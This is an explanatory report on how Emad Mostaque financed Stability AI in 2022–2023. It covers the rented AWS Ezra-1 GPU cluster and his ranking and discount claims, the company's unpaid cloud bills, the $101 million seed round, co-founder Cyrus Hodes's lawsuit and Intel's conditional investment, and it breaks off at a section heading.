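# Emad Mostaque's fundraising and computing cluster for Stability AI, 2022–2023

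## What was Stability AI, and why did it need so much money?

Stability AI is a London company best known for Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture. Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, founded it with Cyrus Hodes and ran it as chief executive until March 2024. In 2022 and 2023 he rented thousands of AI chips from Amazon, raised $101 million at a reported valuation of $1 billion, and took money from the chipmaker Intel as the company ran short of cash.

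Much of what outsiders know about these deals comes from journalists who relied on unnamed former employees and leaked documents. Forbes published two long investigations, in June 2023 and March 2024. *Inside the $1 billion love affair* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024), a Fortune article, describes the investors' side in detail, based on 20 interviews and on balance sheets, pitch decks and correspondence. Mostaque disputes parts of this reporting.

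### The company before August 2022

Before it made image models, Stability AI started with a data hub meant to help international agencies make decisions about Covid-19, according to Turing Post's summary of Forbes. The hub launched in July 2020 at an online event hosted by Stanford University's AI institute, but it never took off. Mostaque then tried other ideas, including a network of vending machines.

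Mostaque's role became paying for other people's research. Volunteer groups and university labs were building image and language models in the open but were short of computing power. He later told the software firm Weights & Biases that he had been "funding the entire open source art space" and had not expected results as good as Stable Diffusion's until at least the following year. Much of the company's early importance therefore came from the chips it could give researchers access to, and those chips were its main expense.

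### Why training an image model costs so much

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. VentureBeat explains that such a model learns to remove random noise that engineers have added to pictures. In each round of training, the model predicts the added noise, and a program measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the many millions of numbers that determine its output. After enough rounds, the model can start from pure noise and remove it bit by bit to produce a new picture, with the user's text guiding each step.

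Diffusion models are trained and run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. Nvidia's A100 was the standard GPU for training in 2022, and Intel sold a rival chip, the Gaudi 2. When a diffusion model works on full-size pictures, every guess involves every pixel, and most of the computation goes into detail that no viewer would notice. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reported that training the strongest models of the time took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100, an older Nvidia GPU.

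They addressed this by compressing the pictures first. One network, which needs training only once, shrinks each picture to a small grid of numbers called a latent. The diffusion model adds and removes noise on that grid, and a decoder then expands the result into a full picture. In Stable Diffusion, a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels holds about 786,000 numbers and its latent about 16,000, a 48-fold reduction.

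That made training cheaper per picture, but the team used the savings to train on an enormous number of pictures. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists the training stages. Those that led to version 1.4, the first public release, add up to about 1.17 million steps. Each step used 2,048 pictures, so the model processed roughly 2.4 billion pictures, counting repeats.

The same card records 150,000 GPU-hours on A100s, where a GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. A single A100 would have needed 17 years. The researchers used 256 at once, which shortens the time to about 24 days. This agrees with the month of training reported in Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*.

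GPUs can share a job like this only if a fast network connects them, because they must pool their corrections after every step. A group of GPUs connected this way is called a cluster. Stability AI rented its cluster from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, named it Ezra-1, and said it had 4,000 A100s. Training one successful model accounts for only part of the bill for such a machine, because the company renting it also pays for failed runs, other models in training and reserved chips that sit idle.

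### What it means to publish the weights

Using a finished model costs very little by comparison. In August 2022 Stable Diffusion needed 6.9 gigabytes of memory on a graphics card, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, and it produced a picture in seconds. The trained model fitted into a file of a few gigabytes.

Stability AI and its partners put that file online. A model has "open weights" when its developer publishes the learned numbers so that anyone can download and run it, though the licence may limit its use. OpenAI's competing model, DALL-E 2, ran only on OpenAI's own servers. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the programmer Willison (2022) wrote that the one crucial difference between the two was that Stable Diffusion's developers "released the whole thing."

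The licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, allows commercial use but attaches conditions, including a ban on "unlawful, exploitative, or misleading use", according to Stability AI's written statement to the US Congress (2023). The download also included a filter for unwanted pictures, with settings that users could change. The licence's limits are legal, and nothing in the software can enforce them once it is on someone's own computer, as BigDATAwire's *Stable Diffusion Creator Stability AI Raises $101M* (2022) pointed out.

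Stability AI paid to train the model, but once it was published, anyone with a good graphics card could use it without paying the company. Stability AI also sold access to the model through a website, DreamStudio. But a former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that for a long time the company was "just giving these models away for free" and looking for revenue elsewhere.

### Who made Stable Diffusion

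The method came from CompVis, a university group led by Björn Ommer. Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann, Dominik Lorenz, Patrick Esser and Ommer published the latent diffusion paper in December 2021 from LMU Munich and Heidelberg University, and released code and trained models with it. By the summer of 2022 Esser worked at Runway, a start-up that sells AI tools for editing video and images.

The group lacked computing power on Stability AI's scale. Rombach and colleagues had limited every experiment to a single A100 when comparing levels of compression, but they had 256 for Stable Diffusion. In CompVis' *README from CompViz/stable-diffusion*, the researchers thank Stability AI for a "generous compute donation" and LAION, a German non-profit that collected the captioned pictures, for its support. In LMU Munich's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022), Ommer credited the added computing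 power and training examples with making his group's model one of the most powerful of its kind.

The press soon credited Mostaque with Stable Diffusion. By 18 August 2022, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* had described the model as "generally considered the brainchild of Mostaque". Ommer disputed this in a June 2023 Forbes investigation, summarised in PetaPixel's *So Many Things Don’t Add Up* (2023). He said that, as far as he knew, Stability AI "did not even know about this thing when we created it", and that the company got involved later and used a large press department to "rebrand history". Forbes also reported that Mostaque issued press releases that did not mention the model's origins.

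Mostaque replied that Stability AI had repeatedly and publicly called itself "a collaborator" in the first release, alongside the LMU group and Runway.

Stability AI's announcements partly support each side. The first, in early August 2022, says that Esser and Rombach led the work and that it built on their earlier research. It also claims some intellectual input for Stability AI through its developer Katherine Crowson. In the second, which accompanied the public release later that month and reached a far larger audience, the company thanked engineers at two other companies but did not mention Esser, Rombach, LMU or Runway. The charge that Mostaque's company hid the model's origins is therefore too broad, though a reader who saw only the second announcement would not have learned them.

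In October 2022 Runway published the next version, 1.5, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. According to the Hugging Face employee julien-c, in the thread *Legal issue(s)*, Stability AI asked the site to take it down and called it a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive replied in the thread that there had been no breach, and he thanked Stability AI for "the compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability AI then withdrew its request. It is unclear from the withdrawal what the parties had agreed in private, and Hugging Face said it did not know. But both the researchers and Runway called Stability AI's contribution a "donation", which suggests they thought it had paid for the training without buying the model.

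Stability AI later hired four of the paper's five authors, all except Ommer, and they led work on subsequent versions. This strengthens the company's claim to those versions, but not to the original method, which was devised in 2021.

### The money before September 2022

Some terms of start-up finance recur from here on. The figures in the examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
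| Seed round | A young company's first large sale of shares to investors | A company with five staff and a prototype sells new shares for $2 million |
| Valuation | The worth of the whole company implied by the price investors pay for their shares | Investors who pay $10 million for a tenth of the shares value the company at $100 million |
| Convertible note | A loan that can later turn into shares, often used when the two sides do not want to fix a valuation | A lender with a 20% discount converts at $8 a share when new investors pay $10 |
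| Compute-for-equity deal | An investment that the company must largely spend on the investor's own chips or cloud service | Of $50 million invested, $40 million goes back to the investor for chips and $10 million is left for wages |

Mostaque provided the initial funding, according to Current Analysis' *Stability AI Raises $1 Billion and the Ire of Competitors* (2022). The company then relied on small sums. "It was very hand-to-mouth," one former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle, adding that Mostaque sought money from family, friends and "anybody who would listen to him". Meanwhile, the company was hiring, partly for a London office, and its AWS bills were growing.

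It fell behind on those bills. The former employee said Stability AI cleared the backlog only when two large investors put in money: Coatue, a New York hedge fund, and Lightspeed Venture Partners, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. Their deal closed on 19 September 2022. Mostaque told Forbes, in a reply quoted by PetaPixel, that there were "some payment timing issues" as the company grew and that all of them "were resolved by August". That would mean the company settled its arrears before the big investors' money arrived, whereas the former employee's account implies that it could not pay for its chips without them. Neither account is backed by an invoice or a bank record, so it is unclear which is right.

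Stability AI's valuation rose faster than its cash. Mathews and Garfinkle report that smaller investors valued the company at $100 million weeks before its large September round. That was about eight times the typical valuation of a seed-stage tech start-up, which they put at $12 million, citing the data firm PitchBook. The September round made Stability AI a "unicorn", a private company worth at least $1 billion.

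Hodes, the co-founder, did not share in that gain. In a lawsuit filed in July 2023, he alleged that he had sold his 15% stake for $100, in two transactions ending in May 2022, because Mostaque had led him to believe the company was essentially worthless. The company called the suit "a clear case of seller's remorse". At the company's $100 million valuation in summer 2022, a 15% stake would have been worth $15 million on paper.

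### Timeline

- Early August 2022: Stability AI unveils Stable Diffusion and gives researchers access to it.
- 22 August 2022: The public can download the weights.
- 19 September 2022: The $101 million seed round closes.
- 17 October 2022: Stability AI announces the round and holds a launch party in San Francisco.
- 4 June 2023: Forbes publishes its first investigation of Mostaque's claims.
- 24 October 2023: Coatue calls on Mostaque to step down and on the company to negotiate a sale.
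- 29 November 2023: Bergen and Metz (2023), in *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers*, report that the company has explored a sale.
- 22–23 March 2024: Mostaque resigns as chief executive and leaves the board, Fortune (2024) reports.

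## What was the AWS cluster, and was it as large and as cheap as Mostaque said?

Ezra-1, the cluster that Stability AI rented from AWS, was one of the largest groups of A100s in the world in 2022. Mostaque told VentureBeat that it would have placed about eighth on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, if the company had submitted it. He was off by two or three places. According to Forbes, he also cited an 80% discount from Amazon, but the only monthly AWS bill to become public suggests a discount closer to 40%.

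### What Stability AI rented

In his reply to Forbes, which PetaPixel quotes, Mostaque called the cluster "an incredibly rare dedicated compute cluster" and said AWS had completed it to Stability AI's requirements in August 2022, before the September funding round. AWS rents out A100 GPUs in machines of eight, called P4d, so 4,000 GPUs would fill 500 machines. Fast links connect the eight GPUs inside each machine, and AWS's network connects the machines.

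The completion date is somewhat uncertain because, in late November 2022, Amazon's *Stability AI selects AWS as its preferred cloud provider* (2022) described the company as still "provisioning" one of the largest clusters of its kind. Amazon may have meant an expansion, or the wording may be loose.

The most detailed technical account is *Faster, More Affordable AI Training in the Cloud* (2024), a customer case study that WEKA, one of Stability AI's storage suppliers, published to promote its software. It reports that the software ran on about 400 of Stability AI's P4d machines, which together have about 3,200 A100s, a fifth fewer than the usual figure. The two numbers can both be right, because WEKA counted only machines running its software, at least a year after the cluster opened. By then Stability AI was also renting machines with H100s, the Nvidia GPU that followed the A100.

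### Why some of the GPUs sat idle

During training, GPUs constantly read new pictures from storage and sit idle when it can't keep up. Stability AI kept its training data on Lustre, a file system that spreads files over many servers. As the researchers' data piled up, managing and cleaning up the files slowed the training cluster. Richard Vencu, who led the team running the company's training systems, told WEKA that just maintaining the file system's contents took tens of thousands of processor-hours a month. Buying spare storage helped at first, but Vencu said a single click could add $100,000 a month to the bill.

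In the spring and summer of 2023, engineers from the two companies moved the working data onto flash drives inside the GPU machines. Stability AI was already paying for those drives but barely using them. The rest of the data stayed in Amazon's cheaper bulk storage until a training run needed it. Vencu said the GPUs could then reach 93% utilisation.

That figure covers only training runs, not any time GPUs spent waiting between jobs. WEKA gives no figure for the period before the change, so the size of the improvement and the use rate in the cluster's first year are unknown. The case study is also inconsistent about speed. Its headline claim is a 35% improvement, or three weeks saved in a 60-day training cycle, but Vencu speaks of two to three weeks saved in twelve, which is 17% to 25%. The advertised 95% cut in storage cost is per terabyte. Stability AI got 15 times the capacity for about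 80% of the old price, so its storage bill fell by only about a fifth.

Amazon claimed that SageMaker, its service for managing training jobs, cut Stability AI's training time and cost by 58%. AWS's *Stability AI builds foundation models on Amazon SageMaker* links that figure to GPT-NeoX, a language model, so the savings may not apply to image models.

### Would it have ranked eighth?

The TOP500 ranks machines by their speed on LINPACK, a test in which a computer solves a large set of linear equations. It records the result in petaflops, or quadrillions of calculations per second. Stability AI never published a result, but other owners of A100 machines did, and their scores allow an estimate of how fast Stability's cluster was.

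Selene, Nvidia's own machine, scored 63.46 petaflops on the November 2022 TOP500 list (TOP500, 2022), and Perlmutter, at a US government laboratory in California, scored 70.87. *Tesla Bulks Up Its GPU-Powered AI Super* (Trader, 2022) gives their GPU counts as 4,480 and 6,144. That is about 14.2 trillion calculations per second per GPU for Selene and 11.5 trillion for Perlmutter. Multiplying these rates by the number of GPUs in Ezra-1 gives the following.

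| Assumed size and speed | Estimated score (petaflops) | Rank, June 2022 | Rank, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 GPUs, as fast as Selene's | 56.7 | 10th | 11th |
| 4,000 GPUs, as fast as Perlmutter's | 46.1 | 10th, in a near tie | 11th, in a near tie |
| 3,200 GPUs, as fast as Selene's | 45.3 | Outside the top ten | 12th |
| 3,200 GPUs, as fast as Perlmutter's | 36.9 | Outside the top ten | 13th |

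The June ranks follow from TOP500's *Highlights* (2022), which lists Selene eighth, China's Tianhe-2A ninth with 61.4 petaflops, and France's Adastra tenth with 46.1. All three dropped one place in November, when Leonardo, a new Italian machine, entered the list above them.

Mostaque's claim was therefore close to correct. To take eighth place in June, Ezra-1 had to beat Selene, which would have required about 4,500 GPUs working as efficiently as Nvidia's. In November it would have needed about 5,000 to beat Perlmutter. According to an article on Stability AI's website, the cluster had "more than 4,000" A100s. If the true number was about 4,500 or higher, the claim could have been correct for June.

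The estimate generously assumes that Amazon's network would have performed as well on the test as the networks in Selene and Perlmutter. Machines running LINPACK constantly exchange results, and Selene's machines do so over InfiniBand, a type of network built for supercomputers. Each P4d machine had a 400-gigabit connection, about a quarter of the capacity of a Selene machine's.

An older type of Amazon cluster gives some idea of the penalty. It had no GPUs and ran on ordinary 25-gigabit Ethernet, yet it ranked 57th in November 2022 and achieved 66% of its theoretical top speed, compared with 80% for Selene. At 66%, 4,000 A100s would have scored about 46.6 petaflops, still just enough to beat Adastra. The rank barely changes because any score between Adastra's 46.1 petaflops and Tianhe-2A's 61.4 earns the same place.

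Stability AI sometimes claimed more in its publicity than Mostaque did to VentureBeat. The company's profile on the machine-learning contest site AIcrowd, *Stability AI*, calls Ezra-1 the world's fifth-largest supercomputer. Even at Selene's efficiency, a cluster would have needed about 6,700 A100s to rank fifth in June 2022 and about 10,500 in November. No published count of the cluster's A100s comes near either number.

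### How it compared with private clusters

The TOP500 is an imperfect guide to AI computing. Many companies choose not to enter their machines. LINPACK also uses high-precision arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses faster, lower-precision arithmetic that GPUs handle especially well. Several machines above Ezra-1's estimated place, including Japan's Fugaku and China's Sunway TaihuLight, have no GPUs, so the list probably understates how useful Ezra-1 was for training.

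Counting A100s gives a fairer comparison. The figures below come from Trader and from State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources*, with speeds from the TOP500 where the cluster's owner submitted one.

| Cluster | A100s | LINPACK speed (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Research SuperCluster | 16,000 (planned for summer 2022) | More than 200, estimated |
| Leonardo, Italy | 13,824 | 174.7 |
| Tesla's training cluster | 7,360 | About 100, estimated |
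| Perlmutter, United States | 6,144 | 70.9 |
| Selene, Nvidia | 4,480 | 63.5 |
| Ezra-1, Stability AI | About 4,000 | 46 to 57, estimated |
| Polaris, United States | 2,240 | 25.8 |

Ezra-1 ranks sixth here, though other companies may have had large undisclosed clusters. Trader estimated Tesla's figure the same way, by scaling up from Selene. Meta planned a machine four times the size of Ezra-1, so Stability AI was not competing with the largest technology companies on hardware. Still, 4,000 A100s was extraordinary for a start-up that had not yet closed its seed round. That is about a tenth of the 41,208 A100s that Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted across all the clusters it tracked.

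### Did Amazon give Stability AI special terms?

Mostaque told Forbes that Stability AI had a "strategic business alliance" with Amazon, and he offered the purpose-built cluster as evidence. Forbes alleged that he had embellished an ordinary transaction to create excitement about the company, partly by citing the 80% discount. A Stability AI spokesperson said there was no special deal. Bratin Saha, Amazon's vice president for machine learning services, said Stability AI's access was no different from other customers'. In his reply, as quoted by PetaPixel, Mostaque defended the alliance but did not mention the discount.

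Amazon's publicity supports part of his account. AWS wrote that Stability AI had chosen it to set up "one of the largest-ever clusters of GPUs in the public cloud". Amazon also treated Stability AI as more than an ordinary customer. The two companies announced their collaboration at AWS's annual conference, and Amazon offered Stable Diffusion to its cloud customers. But the announcement calls AWS the company's "preferred cloud provider", which commits Amazon to very little, and Amazon did not mention a discount or an investment.

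Mathews and Garfinkle note that Microsoft backed OpenAI, and that Amazon and Google later backed Anthropic, in deals worth billions of dollars. Stability AI had no comparable deal. Amazon was its supplier and promoted its work, but did not pay for its computing in exchange for shares.

The denials do not rule out a lower price. Large cloud customers routinely negotiate discounts, so a company can pay well below the list price without having a "special" deal, and Saha's remark was about access, not price. Coatue and Lightspeed reviewed the Amazon contract before they invested, according to Mathews and Garfinkle, but nobody has published it, so the best available evidence on price is a bill.

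### What an hour on one GPU cost

In October 2023 an internal Stability AI financial forecast put the company's AWS bill for August at $7 million. Forbes obtained the document, and Data Center Dynamics' *Stability AI defaulted on payments to AWS, owed Google Cloud and CoreWeave* relays its figures. If 4,000 GPUs ran for all 744 hours of August, they used 2.98 million GPU-hours, which would have cost about $2.35 each.

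AWS's list price for a P4d machine in 2022 was about $32.77 an hour, or $4.10 per GPU, without a commitment. Stability AI was apparently paying about 43% less. An 80% discount would have cut the price to $0.82 per GPU per hour.

AWS customers could get a discount of about 43% without a strategic alliance. AWS advertised a rate of about $2.40 per GPU-hour to any customer who reserved P4d machines for a year, and about $1.45 to those who reserved them for three years. The estimated rate for Stability AI is close to the one-year rate, while $0.82 is far below even the three-year rate.

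The result depends on how many GPUs the bill covered and on what else was in it.

| Assumption | Price per GPU-hour | Discount from list price |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 GPUs, nothing else on the bill | $2.94 | 28% |
| 4,000 GPUs, nothing else on the bill | $2.35 | 43% |
| 5,000 GPUs, nothing else on the bill | $1.88 | 54% |
| 4,000 GPUs, a quarter of the bill for other services | $1.76 | 57% |

The estimated price per A100 falls if the fleet was larger than reported, or if some of the money went on storage, ordinary processors or the costlier H100s. But the discount reaches 80% only under extreme assumptions, either that the bill covered about 11,500 A100s, nearly three times the reported number, or that the A100s accounted for only $2.4 million of the $7 million.

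The full-year forecast leads to a similar conclusion. Stability AI expected to spend $99 million on computing in 2023. At $0.82 per GPU-hour, 4,000 A100s would have cost about $29 million for the year, so the remaining $70 million would have had to go to other computing.

Forbes's allegation concerns what Mostaque said while promoting the company, but the bill dates from August 2023. Credits could have made the effective price much lower for a few months in 2022. Cloud companies often give start-ups credits to spend on their services, and Mostaque mentioned "credits" when he explained the late payments. He has not published anything to show that they lowered the price.

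At $2.35 per GPU-hour, the 150,000 GPU-hours that CompVis recorded for training Stable Diffusion would have cost about $350,000. The full Ezra-1 cluster could have supplied them in under two days and completed almost twenty such training runs in a month. If a tenth of its GPUs sat idle for a month, the company lost about $700,000.

### The unpaid bills

By autumn 2022 Stability AI had spent more than $50 million on operations and cloud services, according to Business Insider, as cited in the article on Stability AI's website. The figure includes running costs other than computing, so it can't be used to check the price per GPU.

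The company was already behind on its payments to Amazon that year. Three former employees told Forbes that AWS had threatened to cut off its access to GPUs over millions of dollars in unpaid bills. Mostaque says the arrears were a matter of payment timing and were settled by August, but the former employee who spoke to Mathews and Garfinkle said they lasted until the investors' money arrived in September. The threat, if AWS made it, fits the former employee's account better, since a supplier is unlikely to go that far over a routine delay.

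Stability AI expected to spend $99 million on computing in 2023, nearly all of the $101 million it had raised in the seed round. According to Data Center Dynamics' report on the October forecast, the company had underpaid AWS by $1 million for July and did not plan to pay the $7 million August bill at the end of October. It also owed $1 million to Google Cloud and $600,000 to CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs.

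Those sums come to $9.6 million, before Amazon's bills for September and October. If each was as large as August's, Stability AI's debts to its computing suppliers were heading towards $24 million. The documentary evidence is stronger than in 2022, because the figures come from the company's own forecast and not only from the memories of former staff. The company was also "not planning to pay" a bill it knew was due, which is hard to describe as a matter of timing.

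## How did Mostaque raise the money, and what did Intel add?

Stability AI had been late in paying Amazon before it unveiled Stable Diffusion in early August 2022. About six weeks later, it had $101 million from investors. It raised far less in 2023, mostly through convertible notes. The largest came from Intel, which set conditions on how the company could spend the money.

### The 2022 round, step by step

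More than a thousand people joined the model's chat channel within three days of its unveiling. Mathews and Garfinkle report that Malachi Price, who worked on investments at Coatue, emailed Mostaque to introduce himself about ten days after the unveiling. Openness was part of the appeal from this first message. Price wrote that he was surprised that many companies building large language models were not truly open source when so much other software was moving that way.

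Within ten days of that email, Mostaque told someone close to him that Coatue had given him a term sheet, a document that sets out the main terms of an investment before the contract is signed. He was also meeting other large venture capital firms, and Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz were interested. In September Coatue agreed to invest $50 million at a $500 million valuation. Lightspeed then joined as co-lead, and the round closed on 19 September, raising $101 million at a $1 billion valuation.

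Stability AI (2022) announced the round on 17 October and named a third lead investor, O'Shaughnessy Ventures, but gave no valuation. Bloomberg Law's *Stability AI Raises Seed Round at $1 Billion Value* (2022) attributed a valuation of "around $1 billion" to one unnamed person, and the company declined to comment on it.

The valuation and the investment both doubled during the negotiations, so the investors' share of the company hardly changed. The exact share depends on whether the valuation includes the new money ("post-money") or excludes it ("pre-money").

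| Reported terms | Stake sold if post-money | Stake sold if pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million at $500 million | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| $101 million at $1 billion | 10.1% | 9.2% |

Press reports of the deal do not state whether the $1 billion valuation was pre-money or post-money. *Complaint* (Hodes, 2023), Hodes's court filing against Mostaque, calls it "post-money". But Hodes is a weak source for the round's terms because he had sold his shares before it, and he dates its closing to August.

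The table is also based on the assumption that everyone paid the same price. Bergen and Metz write that the round "initially" valued the company at $500 million and that further funding led to the higher figure. That could mean Coatue bought in at the lower price and the others paid double, which would have left the investors with about 15% between them.

### What investors checked and what they were told

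The investors had more than a month for due diligence. Two people familiar with the process told Mathews and Garfinkle that the investors looked at revenue figures, spoke to customers, read the Amazon contract and ran a background check on Mostaque. The investors' data scientists also reproduced some of the company's numbers.

Forbes reported in June 2023 that Mostaque had listed UNESCO, the OECD, the World Health Organization and the World Bank as partners when pitching to investors. According to PetaPixel, three of them told Forbes they had no record of a partnership. UNESCO said its only link was to the Covid-19 data project from the company's early days. PetaPixel found nothing about these partnerships in Mostaque's published reply to Forbes.

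Forbes also reported that Stability AI's pitch decks described Midjourney, a rival image generator, as part of the company's "ecosystem", and that Stability AI claimed in them to have "co-created" it. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said Mostaque had made only a "very small" donation. Mostaque responded that in the summer of 2022 the two companies had discussed creating products together, and that his decks had always listed Midjourney as an "independent organization". Such talks would explain why Midjourney appeared in the decks, but they would not make Stability AI its co-creator.

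The checks described to Mathews and Garfinkle did not include asking the four international bodies about the partnerships, which would have been easy. It is unclear whether Coatue or Lightspeed saw or cared about the slides naming those bodies. Neither firm needed a link to the World Bank to see that Stable Diffusion was popular. After the Forbes article, one investor repeatedly told Kate Clark of The Information that they were just a "minority investor" without a board seat and did not know everything.

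### The co-founder's lawsuit

Hodes's lawsuit over his $100 share sale concerns what Mostaque told him as a shareholder before the funding round. Hodes alleges that Mostaque said the company would turn to climate change but was secretly working on an image generator. He also alleges that Mostaque was already negotiating with venture capital firms at a $1 billion valuation by May 2022, when Hodes sold the last of his shares.

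That last allegation is hard to reconcile with Mathews and Garfinkle's account, in which Coatue first wrote in August and initially agreed to half that price. Hodes made a more modest claim in a 2024 brief summarised by Lexis Legal News, saying that internal documents from around the time of the sale forecast a value of $100 million or more within weeks. That forecast is consistent with the price smaller investors paid that summer.

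Stability AI called the suit "without merit", according to *Stability AI cofounder sold stake now worth over $500 million for $100* (Mollman, 2023). The defendants argue that Hodes demanded to leave, proposed the sale, and now wants a windfall from the company's later success. Hodes concedes in his complaint that he decided to "extricate himself" over what he considered misconduct by Mostaque. The dispute is therefore largely about whether he would have sold for so little if he had known of the company's plans.

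Hodes first sued in a federal court in San Francisco, and by early 2024 he was pursuing the case in Delaware's Court of Chancery. The case was still going on in June 2026, when a judge there ruled on which text messages between two spouses at the company had to be handed over, according to *Spousal Privilege Protects Some Texts In $100 Stability AI Shares Sale Case* (Mealey's, 2026).

### Why more money did not come in 2023

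Coatue began to have doubts within months of the launch party. Its partner Sri Viswanath had joined Stability AI's board after the round, and by the end of January 2023 he had told the company it should hire a new chief executive, according to a person who spoke to Mathews and Garfinkle. David Cahn, the Coatue partner who had worked most closely with Mostaque, left for Sequoia that month.

Investors still wanted Mostaque to raise more money. *Stability AI looks to raise funds at $4B valuation* (Roof, Bergen and Miller, 2023) reported in March that the company was seeking a valuation four times that of the previous autumn. Stability met at least three investment firms (Altimeter, Redpoint and Maverick Ventures), and the computer maker Dell showed interest at one point. None of these talks led to a new round.

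Price was one obstacle, and access to the "data room", the confidential documents that a company opens to prospective investors, may have been another. A former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that Mostaque promised the data room in two weeks but that it never appeared. Mostaque replied that existing and strategic investors who asked for access got it, and that others did not because the company had never begun a formal process. He also disputes that there were formal talks about a valuation.

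That spring, investors lent the company a smaller sum, less than $25 million, through a convertible note, according to people with knowledge of the deal cited in Bloomberg Law's *Stability AI Secures Convertible Note After Fundraising Struggle* (2023). The note meant the two sides didn't have to agree on a valuation at a time when the company reportedly wanted $4 billion and nobody was willing to pay it.

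A Stability AI spokesman denied the report and said the company had not been "actively fundraising" or launched a formal round. It may well not have launched one, since companies often sound out investors first. The claim that it was not fundraising at all is harder to believe, given the number of people who described the meetings.

The Forbes article appeared that June, and relations with the existing investors worsened almost immediately. Lightspeed also told the company's leaders that it was surprised by how little cash they had and that some recent figures did not match earlier discussions, according to documents that Mathews and Garfinkle reviewed. Mostaque approached Nvidia too, but the talks broke down after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, asked tough questions, according to a Forbes account relayed in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI fights for survival amid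 financial turmoil*.

### How quickly the money ran out

By October 2023 Stability AI was spending about $8 million a month on bills and payroll, according to two people who spoke to Bergen and Metz. In a post on X that he later deleted, Mostaque put August's revenue at $1.2 million and said the company was on track for $3 million in November.

At $8 million a month, $101 million would have lasted 12.6 months from the closing of the round, until early October 2023. Revenue and the spring note should have made it last into 2024. But an internal forecast from October, obtained by Forbes, showed less than $4 million in cash, so the company must have been spending more than $8 million a month for much of the year.

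The same forecast put 2023 costs at $153 million and revenue at $11 million. The costs were the $99 million for computing and $54 million for other expenses, which The Decoder describes as personnel.

| Monthly rate | Amount | How long $101 million lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Spending reported by Bergen and Metz | $8 million | 12.6 months |
| The same, less August's revenue | $6.8 million | 14.9 months |
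| Average cost in the October forecast | $12.75 million | 7.9 months |
| The same, less average revenue | $11.8 million | 8.5 months |

Computing alone averages $8.25 million a month in the forecast, more than the entire lower estimate. The most likely explanation is that the two figures measure different things. Bergen and Metz's sources may have counted only what the company had paid out, while the forecast counted all costs, paid or unpaid. Stability AI was leaving cloud bills unpaid at the time, which would reduce the sources' figure but not the forecast's. Spending may also have fallen by the autumn.

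The forecast is consistent with the near-empty bank account. If costs and revenue were spread evenly over the year, the company lost about $106 million between January and September. The seed round and the spring note had raised at most $126 million, and the company had spent part of that in the last months of 2022.

The company planned to make most of its money in 2024 by reselling computing power. Data Center Dynamics, again relaying Forbes, reports that the October document projected $139 million from this "managed services" business, about 98% of the year's revenue, leaving about $3 million for everything else, including the company's own models. One employee told Forbes that "there wasn't any management happening", meaning that the company would just pass on chips it had rented.

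### What Intel paid, and on what terms

Intel had its own reasons to help. It was trying to sell Gaudi 2 chips in a market that Nvidia dominated, and in September 2023 it presented Stability AI as the "anchor customer" of a new AI supercomputer. The next month it invested in the company. Three news organisations have described the deal differently:

- Bergen and Metz, writing for Bloomberg, reported a convertible note of just under $50 million, partly conditional on Stability AI using Intel's chips.
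- Smith (2024), in *Stability AI’s Intel fundraise came with hefty hardware purchase commitments, sources say*, an article for the news site Sifted, reported that the company had to spend most of the round on access to Intel's hardware. A smaller part, which included money from other investors, had no such condition.
- Forbes reported that Intel had put in only $20 million of the $50 million.

These accounts can all be true if Intel agreed to $50 million and had paid $20 million by the time Forbes reported on the deal. A convertible note can also come with a commitment to buy hardware, so Bloomberg's description of the deal does not conflict with Sifted's. But if either Sifted or Forbes is right, Stability AI received well under $50 million that it could spend freely.

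How much it could spend freely depends on what the $20 million was.

| Possible reading | Paid in | Free to spend on wages and old bills |
|---|---|---|
| The full sum arrived, and Forbes is wrong | Just under $50 million | Less than $25 million |
| Intel paid $20 million, mostly tied to its hardware | $20 million | Less than $10 million |
| The $20 million was the untied part, and the rest had not arrived | $20 million | $20 million |

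A Stability AI spokesperson told Bergen and Metz that the capital it had received was "not contingent on any specific hardware or cloud service to date". That contradicts the first two readings but fits the third, because money with conditions attached might not have arrived yet. The third reading would reconcile the company's denial with all three reports, but nobody involved has confirmed it. Even on the most generous reading, the money would cover only about three months of spending at $8 million a month.

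A former Intel employee told Smith that "Stability can't pay salaries with that part of the investment", meaning the part tied to hardware. The employee also said the deal cost Intel practically nothing, because Intel was going to build the supercomputer anyway and wanted someone to use it. The hardware was still of some use to Stability AI, since computing made up about two-thirds of its forecast costs. But the company would save money only if it moved work off the chips it already rented, and it could not use Intel's hardware to pay what it owed Amazon.

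### The Gaudi 2 machine

Intel planned to build the supercomputer with 4,000 Gaudi 2 chips, about the same as the number of A100s in Ezra-1. In December 2023, Stability AI's *Behind the Compute* gave three reasons for choosing Gaudi 2.

Stability AI cited availability and price as its reasons for choosing Intel. The company wrote that other suppliers had waiting times of up to a year, while Intel could start at once, and that the code for its most popular models already ran on Gaudi 2. It also wrote that Gaudi 2 offered top performance for less than contemporary chips, but gave no figures.

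The third was the ability to train larger models. Each Gaudi 2 has 96 gigabytes of memory, 16 more than competing chips, so it can hold more of a model at once. The company also said the links were six times faster than Ezra-1's. It gave their speed as 2.4 gigabits per second but evidently meant terabits, since Ezra-1's machines had 400-gigabit connections.

These reasons are plausible for a company short of chips and cash, but the post does not mention that Intel had just invested in Stability AI. If Smith's sources are right, the company also chose Gaudi 2 because it had promised to spend Intel's money on it. The post calls Stability AI "one of the largest customers" for the machine, so the company was again renting its hardware.

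### The break with Coatue and Lightspeed

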